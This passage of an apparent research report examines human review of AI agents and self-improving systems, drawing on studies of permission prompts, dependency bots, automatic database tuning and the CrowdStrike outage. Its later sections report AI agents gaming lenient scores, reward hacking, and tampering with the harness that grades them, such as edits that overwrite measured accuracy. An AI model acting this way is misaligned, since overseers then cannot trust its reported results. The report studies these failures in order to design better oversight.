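Defenders of human review can reply that the permission-prompt study tested an especially bad form of it, since nobody can think carefully about a hundred commands in an afternoon. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and contrasts a reviewer who reads each of five requests with one who is on the three-hundredth and keeps clicking "approve". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent developers moving beyond yes-or-no prompts, for example by letting people review a plan before the agent starts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software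 practitioners adjusted how closely they oversaw an agent based on risk, trust and time pressure. The study recommends showing more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which fits this reply well. So does the refund draft, a single decision about two sentences that the owner can read side by side. Some parts of the reply have better evidence than others.

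Asking less often has the weakest support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

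| | Asked about everything | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked, in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not make people stricter. The group that set its own rules blocked the least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then said yes when the assistant asked. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. But Yan added participants to that group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone allowed.

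The study can't rule out fatigue, either. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, while the worst results in the Claude Code study came after 50. The safest conclusion is probably that shortening a very long stream of prompts helps people who would otherwise stop reading, but shortening a brief one achieves little.

Better information has stronger support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent by themselves. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from raw data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

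| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests caught | Good requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence display made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the summary.

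The drawbacks of giving reviewers better information depend on how rare harmful changes are. At the rates in the table, a reviewer who handles 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, would catch about three more harmful ones with the best display than with the short description. They would also block nearly 60 more good ones and take almost five hours longer. Even these estimates are optimistic, because people who find something wrong with half the requests have more reason to stay alert than people who find something wrong with one in a hundred.

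Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record an agent shows of its work, and their 12 participants found errors faster with the new version. Accuracy barely changed, and when participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

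The form of an AI's explanation can strongly affect how often reviewers accept its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to receive no AI advice or one of three kinds. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the diagnosis alone or with step-by-step reasoning followed it about 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed the wrong top choice 63% to 80% of the time. A list may give the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives. This complicates the earlier suggestion that the assistant offer the owner a second wording, because more options might lead the owner to accept more bad drafts as well as more good ones.

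Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points higher than with no advice. Some of that gain came from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it just gave an answer. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong, the reasoning had no clear advantage.

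For larger decisions, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four kinds of supervision with 48 people using a live website. When people supervised through plans, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting those that still occurred. Reviewing a plan seems to work mainly by preventing problematic actions. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is consistent with that, because people may reject a plan just to steer the work. It doesn't show that they would notice a hidden mistake, and the programmers who reviewed whole functions missed most of the hidden mistakes in them.

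The reply is therefore partly right. A reviewer who sees one refund draft, with the facts needed to judge it, should do much better than 13.6%. But even in the best results here, reviewers missed about a quarter of harmful requests, in an experiment where such requests were unusually common.

The source of those facts matters as well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports on their own work with records of what they had done, and the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A short report has to omit things, but the agent chooses which ones. If the owner sees only the assistant's summary of why the refund line should change, the owner can't catch a problem that the summary omits. The screen should instead show the old and new lines, the current sentence from the policy page and the test results, all copied from the records.

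## Learning from software that already updates itself

Conventional software offers evidence on both tools that act and tools that advise. Some programs change themselves, measure the result and undo the change if the result is disappointing. Programmers also have years of experience with bots that propose updates for a person to approve, where the reviewer has to judge a change before seeing what it does.

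### Indexes that a database adds and removes

A database index, like the index of a book, lets software find particular records without reading a whole table, but it takes up space and the database has to keep it current. In *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, Das, Grbic and colleagues say that managing indexes is challenging even for expert administrators, and they describe a service that does it automatically for customers of Microsoft's cloud database.

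According to Microsoft, the service analyzes the queries that run on a database and recommends creating indexes that should speed them up, or dropping indexes that are duplicates or haven't been used for 90 days. If the customer allows automatic changes, the service applies the recommendation during a quiet period. It then measures performance for 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run, and reverts the change if performance doesn't improve significantly.

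Under that last rule, a change must be shown to help, so an index that makes no difference is removed. The same rule would suit an assistant's instructions, because a file that gains a harmless but useless line every week soon becomes hard to read.

Customers can also veto a single change. Microsoft Azure's *Find and apply performance recommendations* explains that the service never automatically applies a recommendation the customer has discarded, unless the customer puts it back on the list. However, Microsoft's *Improved Automatic Tuning boosts your Azure SQL Database performance* reports that one release cut the wait before the service acts from about 12 hours to a few minutes, and the time to revert a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less. Microsoft in effect gave customers less time to veto changes in exchange for faster rollback. That makes sense for an index, because an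 hour of slow queries rarely does lasting harm, but it would make less sense for the refund line, where harm can remain after the change is reverted.

Applying a recommendation by hand can be riskier than letting the service act. An administrator who copies the recommended command and runs it directly gets neither the measurement nor the automatic reversal. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) points out that pressing the "Apply" button provides both. A company could easily create the same gap by testing the edits its assistant publishes but not the drafts the owner pastes into the file.

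By default, new Azure SQL servers don't create or drop indexes automatically. The only automatic change they make by default is to query plans, which determine how the database carries out each query. When a new plan runs slower than the previous one, the database returns to the old plan. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference on its page about these defaults, but going back to something that recently worked is a safer default than trying something new. However, Microsoft's Fabric version of the database does create indexes automatically by default.

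Microsoft says it has perfected the mechanism on several million databases and that a loss of performance is unlikely. Its documentation doesn't give the number of customers who let the service change indexes or the share of changes it reverts. A company with a self-changing assistant should record both. A low share of reversals is good news only if the measurement could have detected a bad change.

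Reverting a whole change can also lose its benefits. Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues describe a more selective method in Oracle's database. If a new index slows one query, the database keeps the index and returns only that query to a plan that worked well. The support assistant could keep a new instruction for most customers and restore the old one for people who bought through a reseller, if the company can tell that they are the ones the new instruction misleads.

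Measurement takes time, though. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026) compared index recommendations from GPT-5 with those from a conventional tuning tool. Testing the recommendations often took far longer than producing them, largely because the database had to build each index first. The gap is probably wider for an assistant, which could draft forty new instructions before the company has gathered enough conversations to judge one.

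### Bots that propose updates

Most programs depend on packages that other people write and keep revising. A dependency bot checks for new versions and opens a pull request when it finds one. A pull request is a ready-made edit to the project's files that a maintainer can merge or close. This design is advisory-only, but a maintainer can accept the advice with one click.

In 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin studied 7,470 JavaScript projects for their paper *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* Some projects used a bot called Greenkeeper, some displayed a badge that turned red when a dependency was out of date, and some used neither. Maintainers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Even so, projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and those with the badge upgraded 1.4 times as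 often.

The badge did surprisingly well for a passive alert, compared with those in hospitals. It may have helped that the badge sits on the project's public page, where users can see it and complain. The projects also chose their own tools, so maintainers who already cared about updates may have been more likely to adopt one.

Automatic tests did little to reassure maintainers, who merged 32% of the pull requests that triggered a test run and 27% of those that didn't. Only 24% of the runs failed, so at least 44 of every 100 tested updates passed but went unmerged. Maintainers had some reason for caution, since projects with the bot made about one downgrade for every six upgrades, typically two or three days after the upgrade. Mirhosseini and Parnin take these downgrades as a sign that the new version had broken something.

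Results for a later bot look much better. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, in 1,823 projects. Maintainers merged 70% of about 500,000 routine updates, and the median merge took about four hours. But the study included only projects that had merged at least ten of Dependabot's pull requests, which leaves out anyone who tried the bot and ignored it. The Greenkeeper study required only that a project had received one pull request, so we can't tell how much of the rise from a third to 70% reflects a better bot.

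An unmerged update hasn't always been rejected, either. He et al. examined ten closed pull requests and found that Dependabot itself had closed nine, because a newer version had come out or a maintainer had already upgraded by hand. The owner of the support assistant might likewise ignore a draft and fix the refund line in their own words, which a count of accepted drafts would miss.

Maintainers responded to evidence from other projects when they had it. Dependabot can show a compatibility score, the share of test runs that passed when other projects made the same update. Maintainers merged 30% of updates with a score below 80%, and 80% of updates with a perfect score. But only 3.4% of pull requests had a score, probably because most updates had too few test results. An assistant's owner has even less of this evidence, because no other company has tried the same line in the same instructions.

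GitHub refused to let Dependabot merge its own updates, arguing that malicious packages could then spread without a maintainer's supervision. Some maintainers added the feature themselves, and other tools automatically merged about 8% of the pull requests. One developer reported almost never looking at them because the project's tests determined whether they were merged. This shows that some maintainers want automatic merging, but not that it is safe. GitHub's concern also applies to the support assistant, which learns from customers' tickets. A customer could plant a sentence in a ticket to influence the next draft.

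### Pull requests written by AI agents

AI coding agents now write pull requests. These change a project's code rather than the agent itself, but they resemble the refund draft more closely than a new version number does, because a language model wrote them for one project. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted how many of these pull requests maintainers of popular Python projects had merged by November 2025.

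| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, compared with about 85% of those by people. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, and without it the share merged falls to 55%. Codex's lead may be due in large part to the projects people used it on. After Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for differences between projects, Claude Code did better than Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

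Newer agents are considerably more capable, so these figures are better evidence of how widely acceptance varies than of its present level. Estimates differ even for the same agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts Copilot's acceptance rate at 45% rather than 69%. One possible reason is that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only closed pull requests, which leaves out any that nobody had dealt with. Acceptance also varies by task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but 66.1% of new features.

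Developers often revise AI-assisted code before it is accepted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes, so about 46% of all the requests were accepted as first written. That figure would be more relevant than the merge rate to a company deciding whether its assistant could publish drafts unaided.

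Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the people's, or less often, and most of the differences weren't significant. This is reassuring about agents working with maintainers, but it is little evidence of what would happen without the maintainers, because automatic merging would also let in the changes that they rejected or corrected.

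It is hard to tell from the records how closely maintainers look at changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study in which the median pull request received no comment on any line of code, whether an agent or a person wrote it, but a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. When reviewers do comment, they sometimes supply knowledge that isn't visible in the change. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, such as a function. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many references. The assistant's owner can also supply such knowledge by pointing out that resellers have their own refund terms.

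### Security updates and the CrowdStrike failure

Waiting for a maintainer is riskier when an update fixes a known security flaw, because attackers can read about the flaw too. He et al. found that maintainers merged about 75% of Dependabot's security updates, a slightly higher share than for routine updates, but took longer to merge them. Security fixes took an average of 3.5 days to merge in projects that had also set up routine updates, and 8.2 days in other projects. The medians were about 4 and 18 hours, so a minority of very slow merges accounts for most of the waiting. The averages leave out fixes that maintainers never merged.

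Dependencies were more up to date after projects adopted the bot. In 613 projects, the average dependency was 49 days behind its latest version when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days behind three months later. The average had already fallen from 74 days in the three months before adoption, so the later drop can't all be credited to the bot. The median, however, barely changed before adoption (from 16 days to 14) and then dropped to 4. This is only indirect support for automatic security updates, because a person must approve Dependabot's updates. It suggests that prompting people removes some of the delay, and the slow merges show how much of the remaining delay automatic installation could remove.

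An automatic update can also spread a mistake before anyone has time to react. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, which watches for signs of attack, crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike updates the program itself and, separately, sends out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new threats. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as configuration data, not code.

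In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble for five months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed the computer.

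CrowdStrike had several checks, but they all missed the same problem. The validator for new rules assumed that the program would supply 21 values. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted anything in the last field. The company had tested the rule type under heavy load when it was new, but didn't run each later rule through the program before releasing it. In a statement reposted by Publicnow (2024), the company said it had relied on the original tests, the validator and the success of earlier rules. None of those successes had involved the 21st value, so they didn't show that a rule using it would work.

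A staged release sends a change to a few machines first, and to more only if those keep working. This would probably have limited the damage to the first group. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules this way, starting with a small test group and waiting at each step before moving to a larger one. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules.

Rollback would have been a poor substitute because Falcon loads early while Windows is starting, so a computer that had crashed could crash again before it received a corrected file. CrowdStrike reports that by 29 July, ten days after the crashes, the number of Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

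Asking customers to approve every rule would have been a poor safeguard. Their administrators had no way to see that a value was missing, and judging by how people handle permission prompts, most would have clicked "yes". A trial on a few hundred computers would have exposed the fault even if nobody understood it.

Because the assistant's instructions are also "only" text, a company might test them too lightly. Suppose the assistant's refund code has an option for partial refunds that nobody has ever used and that pays customers twice. A new instruction to offer partial refunds could pass any review of its wording and still trigger the fault. To catch it, the company would have to run the new instruction with the real code, using test accounts.

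### Measuring whether a change worked

A staged release reveals a fault only if the first stage is large enough. If a share *f* of cases show the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* cases is:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Testing on a handful of computers is enough to catch a rule that crashes nearly every computer, but rarer errors take larger trials. If a new line about refunds misleads one customer in 100, the company needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance that at least one includes the error. If the company relies on complaints and only one misled customer in ten complains, it needs about 3,000 conversations for the same chance of hearing about the error. The customers in the trial also have to resemble the rest. A trial limited to people who bought directly would not reveal a problem that affects only people who bought through resellers.

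| | Index change | Dependency update | Falcon rule | Refund line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a bad change | Slower queries | Failed tests or broken features | Crashed computers | Wrong answers, if somebody checks them |
| Time until it shows | 30 minutes to 72 hours | From the first test run to several days | Almost none, once the program uses the rule | Possibly weeks |
| What rollback can't undo | A spell of slow queries | Whatever the broken version did | The crashes | Promises already made to customers |
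| Who gets it first | One database | One project | Everyone in July 2024, now a test group | Whichever customers the company chooses |

The assistant's main disadvantage, shown in the top row, is that the effects of a change are harder to measure. A database usually runs many of the same queries before and after a new index, so the service can compare their speeds. Customers ask an assistant different questions every week, and the figures a company already collects can make a bad change look good. An assistant that wrongly tells customers they have 30 days to get a refund will probably get fewer complaints at first than one that correctly says 14. If the company kept whichever wording led to fewer reopened tickets, it might well keep the wrong one.

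Checking answers against the policy page would solve that problem, but only because the company has written down the correct refund period. There is no such page for how apologetic the assistant should sound or how soon it should hand an angry customer to a person. For changes like those, somebody has to read a sample of conversations from before and after the edit, preferably without knowing which is which.

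## Checking how self-changing AI agents behave

Two systems described in late 2026 come close to what the support assistant would do. AskALCF, at Argonne National Laboratory, drafts fixes to its own documentation, and people decide whether to use them. The Infinity Machine, built by one independent researcher, can rewrite its own instructions and tools if the rewrite passes an automatic check. Neither has put a change of its own into regular use. AskALCF's drafts have not yet passed human review, and the Infinity Machine's only serious attempt failed the check.

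### A support assistant that cannot merge its own fixes

Users of Argonne's supercomputers ask an assistant called AskALCF how to do things like log in or submit a job. It searches the laboratory's documentation and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A bad answer can come from a missing page, a failed search, a poor instruction, a mistake by the model or a broken tool. Different teams fix these problems, so nobody can tell from a low score alone what to change.

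In *AskALCF*, the system looks for the cause by first ruling out broken tools, then checking whether the passages it had found were enough to answer the question. If they weren't, it runs a wider search of the whole collection. If that search finds the answer, the original search was at fault; if not, the page is missing and somebody needs to write it. If the original passages were good enough, the system looks for other evidence, such as a citation to a page that doesn't exist, which suggests the model was at fault. A second AI agent audits each diagnosis but can overrule it only when that agent can check the evidence independently. The system can then draft a missing page for a person to review, but its account has no permission to merge the page into the live documentation.

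At first, the system could not assign a cause to 900 of 2,174 answers (41.4%). After staff improved the diagnostic rules and prompts, that number fell to 309 (14.2%), mostly because the old version had often failed to reach any verdict on the search. Agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 answers. Staff had used 98 of those answers to guide their improvements, so the other 52 are a fairer test, and agreement on those rose from 35 to 40. Five answers is a small gain, given that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 to 11 of 171 diagnoses. The experts still disagreed with 12 of the 52 diagnoses, and a wrong diagnosis leads to a fix for the wrong problem.

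People proposed these improvements. They tried 12 changes and kept three. The gains are therefore better evidence that staff can improve a tool by studying its logs than that the tool can improve itself.

The team also tested two repairs offline. One changed the instructions of an assistant that asked users too many unnecessary questions. On 288 past questions, the change cut the number of clarifying questions from 128 to 101 with one model and from 68 to 37 with another. But the assistant also failed to ask a necessary question more often (up from 4 times to 9 with the first model and from 17 to 24 with the second), which a company would have missed if it had counted only the unnecessary questions.

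The other repair added a page about AI coding assistants. When the team gave the model the new page directly, the share of relevant facts in its answers rose from 7% to 20%. An unrelated page of the same length did not produce a similar rise. In regular use, the search would have to find the page first, which is often harder. Across the wider set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the search results were already in the documentation, so an assistant that wrote a new page for every gap would usually be adding documentation when the problem was the search.

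By November 2026, no documentation change had passed review and reached the live system. The review process was new, so this doesn't mean that reviewers had judged the drafts bad. But the process had in effect stopped every change, good and bad, and users had gained nothing from the drafts.

Of the laboratory's tickets marked complete, 18% had not been resolved, and staff had never marked 319 resolved tickets as complete. If the support assistant treated every ticket marked complete as a success, it would learn from many answers that hadn't helped.

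### A research agent with a locked test

The agent described in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) works on research problems whose answers a program can check. It can edit its instructions, tools, skills and a file of lessons called the playbook, but not the software that scores it, limits its spending and stores old versions. Ganesan's rule is that the agent can edit whatever it might have a good reason to change, except anything that would let it change its own grade. This rule would work for other tools.

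To change itself, the agent reads the records of recent runs, proposes one limited edit and predicts what the edit will fix. The locked software checks that the edit touches no more than 12 files and none of the locked ones. It then grades the edited version on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, and compares its scores with the current version's. It accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the software holds the edit for a person to review, because a jump that large may well come from a flaw in the test.

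The one edit to go through this process added four lessons to the playbook, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had already tried. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the software rejected the edit because it raised the cost to 2.02 times that of the current version. The rejection seems reasonable, because a gain of 0.017 is within the range that Ganesan treats as noise. The second set couldn't have shown an improvement, since the current version already had full marks. One rejection isn't enough to show whether the check can distinguish good edits from bad ones.

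The limits apply to each edit relative to the current version, so small losses can add up over many edits. Five accepted edits could in principle lower the score by 0.15 and raise the cost to 7.6 times the original (1.5⁵). The database service described earlier avoids this problem by keeping an index only if it clearly helps. A company that accepts edits for being "no worse" could also compare each one with a fixed early version.

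The agents behaved worse on their research tasks. Four times, they exploited a scoring rule that was too lenient, usually within one round of work. When the goal was to build the smallest possible model that could add numbers, they reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by moving the other values into the program as constants. In a search for planets, one agent noted that some kinds of claim had no cap on credit and submitted 240 of them. Of 39 runs that appeared to beat the previous solution, eight owed some or all of their gain to scoring that Ganesan later corrected. The agents openly described two of the four exploits in their own notes or reports, so reading those is an easy precaution.

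A different kind of error got past every check. In one run, an agent wrote its own scoring program for a sorting problem in which fewer steps are better, but entered the range backwards. A 186-step solution scored 1.0, the 180-step record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179-step solution would have scored 0.364. The locked software had tested the program on known examples, a second agent had tried 23 ways to cheat it, and a third had checked the final answer independently. These checks tested whether a solution sorted its inputs, but not whether a better solution scored higher. No agent found a 179-step solution, so the mistake did no damage. Ganesan had made the same mistake on an earlier task but noticed it before any agent started work.

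### Deciding with a hidden grade

An obvious defence against agents exploiting the scores they can see is to use scores they can't see to decide which changes to keep. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, does this. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. The rewritten agent worked on programming and machine-learning tasks, guided by visible scores. Software then graded its final answers on hidden data and kept the rewrite only if the average grade beat the best so far. It kept seven of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years got 0.749.

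Keeping the version with the best of many noisy grades favours lucky versions, so part of that rise may be chance. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one wrongly accepted rewrite can misdirect the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on it. But the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that weren't used in the run, so luck can't explain all of the improvement. A version from about halfway through did better than the final one on two of those benchmarks, so a higher grade doesn't always mean a better agent.

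The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. In this test, they had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and the team checked whether the code was still faster when it ran inside a larger program. The share of cases with reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% halfway through and 32% at the end, or from about 21 of 38 cases to 12. The engineers' agent had about 15, so with this few cases, the final agent's lead over it could easily be chance. The fall is still encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for less reward hacking. One likely reason for it is that solutions had to hold up on hidden data.

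Even with the data hidden, an agent's edit changed how its own evaluation ran. One scoring script crashed on all its cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. Most owners would welcome that repair, but a harmful patch might have got through in the same way.

| | AskALCF | Infinity Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts a change into effect | A person | Software, unless the gain is suspiciously large | Software |
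| What a change must do | Satisfy the reviewer | Do no worse than the current version, within limits | Beat the best hidden grade so far |
| Changes adopted | No documentation changes yet | None of 1 | 7 of 99 |
| Main weakness so far | Good fixes don't reach users | Scoring rules with mistakes in them | Noisy grades |

It is less clear whether a system that has improved itself gets better at making further improvements. In a direct test, searches led by a self-improved AIDE² agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for searches led by the engineers' agent. Wen (2026) reviews the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that systems can retain useful changes, but that studies haven't established that improvement reliably accelerates. Changes may also stop helping when the underlying model is replaced. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites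 a self-improved program that helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. The support assistant's earlier edits therefore need retesting if its owner switches models.

### When a tool influences its own grade

An AI agent that edits its own code may be able to change how software runs, scores or records its work. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in published records from five systems. In their simplest example, two lines in a long, otherwise harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. An AI auditor flagged at least one suspect edit in 18% to 85% of rounds, depending on the system. Suspect edits often remained in the versions that led to the best agent.

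Those rates are uncertain because nobody knows the true number of bad edits. When Wang and colleagues planted known examples, the auditor found 75% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. One round can contain many harmless edits, so false alarms could add up. The definition of tampering is also broad enough to include honest mistakes. Still, about 74% of rounds were suspect in Hyperagents, where agents cannot edit the evaluator that scores them. Locking the evaluator is not enough if the agent can still change what reaches it or what happens to the result.

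Sometimes the test needs to change, for example when the company changes its refund policy. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a gain after such a change may come from the new test instead of better behaviour. It suggests scoring the same fixed set of versions with both tests and comparing the results with a protected reference. For the support assistant, the company could run last month's and this month's instructions through both the old and new tests, then compare the scores with a person's judgement of some of the answers.

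*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if a tool can predict an automatic check's decisions, the check must sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or fail to accept one that is. The proof uses a change built to be good if the check rejects it and bad if the check accepts it, so either decision is wrong. The theorem doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, and an assistant that edits refund instructions is unlikely to construct such a case. But the result is a reason to keep the details of the check out of the material that the assistant reads.

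Even a basic check is much better than none. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, let a coding agent rewrite itself without testing how well the new versions solved tasks. Software checked only that each version ran, had the required parts and changed nothing off limits. The agent's average score on three benchmarks rose from 62.7% to 76.1%. Without those checks, it fell to 52.0%. Because the checks didn't measure quality, they could still accept a worse version. In one run, two of the five accepted versions did worse than the one before.

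The same experiment shows the risk of using one test too often. Two other methods chose new versions by their scores on the first benchmark. They raised that score from 60% to 87% and 88%, but their scores on the other two benchmarks ended within about one point of where they began. With a second model, some of the gains carried over to the other benchmarks. An assistant that keeps rewriting its instructions against the same few hundred past questions could get better at those questions without getting better at helping new customers.

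### Errors that carry into later changes

An error in a self-change can also affect later changes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains one way this happens. An agent stores a wrong lesson, follows it in later tasks, and then draws new lessons from its records of those tasks. The new lessons repeat the error, so deleting the original lesson may not remove it. If the support assistant stored a note that resellers' customers get 30 days, it would promise 30 days in later conversations, and the records of those conversations could seem to confirm the note.

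Rewriting can introduce errors even when the original material is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without stored notes. The model wrote notes from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After repeated revisions, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

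The fall from 100% is a little misleading, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger test with ten runs on 33 puzzles gives a fairer picture. The average was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. Newer models that managed their own notes also improved at first and then declined:

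| Accuracy on the puzzles | No notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Because the middle column shows the highest point of each run, chance alone would likely have produced some decline afterwards. But two of the four models ended up worse than they had been with no notes, and a short trial would have ended while the notes still seemed to help. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarizing them only when there is a reason to, instead of after every task.

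Written instructions can get worse in the same way. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models repeatedly tried to improve expert-written instructions without testing the results. The pass rate of agents using the new versions fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no instructions.

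When the models rewrote the experts' instructions, they mostly lost the points that only the experts knew. To identify these points, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten sets of instructions on the same topic without seeing the experts' version. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the experts' points that appeared in all ten sets had survived, compared with only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring these lost points recovered much of the lost performance.

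The support assistant's most valuable instructions are probably of this kind. A model that can write general instructions, such as being polite and checking the order number, still can't infer that resellers have their own refund terms, so a rewrite meant to tidy the file is likely to drop the sentence that matters most. The models in the study had to look for problems in every round and got no feedback, so an assistant that edits one line in response to evidence should lose less. An owner can reduce the risk further by rejecting whole-file rewrites and marking the lines that contain company knowledge. In the study, marking such content without changing the text raised the pass rate by 4.8 points.

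Other evidence suggests that stored lessons cause a substantial share of new failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had reliably solved without memory. An AI judge traced 52% of them to a stored item the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of all the failures. In most of the other memory-related failures, the item was correct but didn't fit the situation, or the agent misapplied it. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 48%, so a company shouldn't blame stored lessons for every new failure.

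A lesson can also go out of date. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), an agent without learned skills solved 16 of 50 tasks that contained irrelevant or misleading files, while an agent that had learned skills in cleaner conditions solved only 9. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that wrong early skills kept harming later work, and that a small set of well-revised skills worked better than a large collection of separate ones.

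### Unsafe behaviour after harmless work

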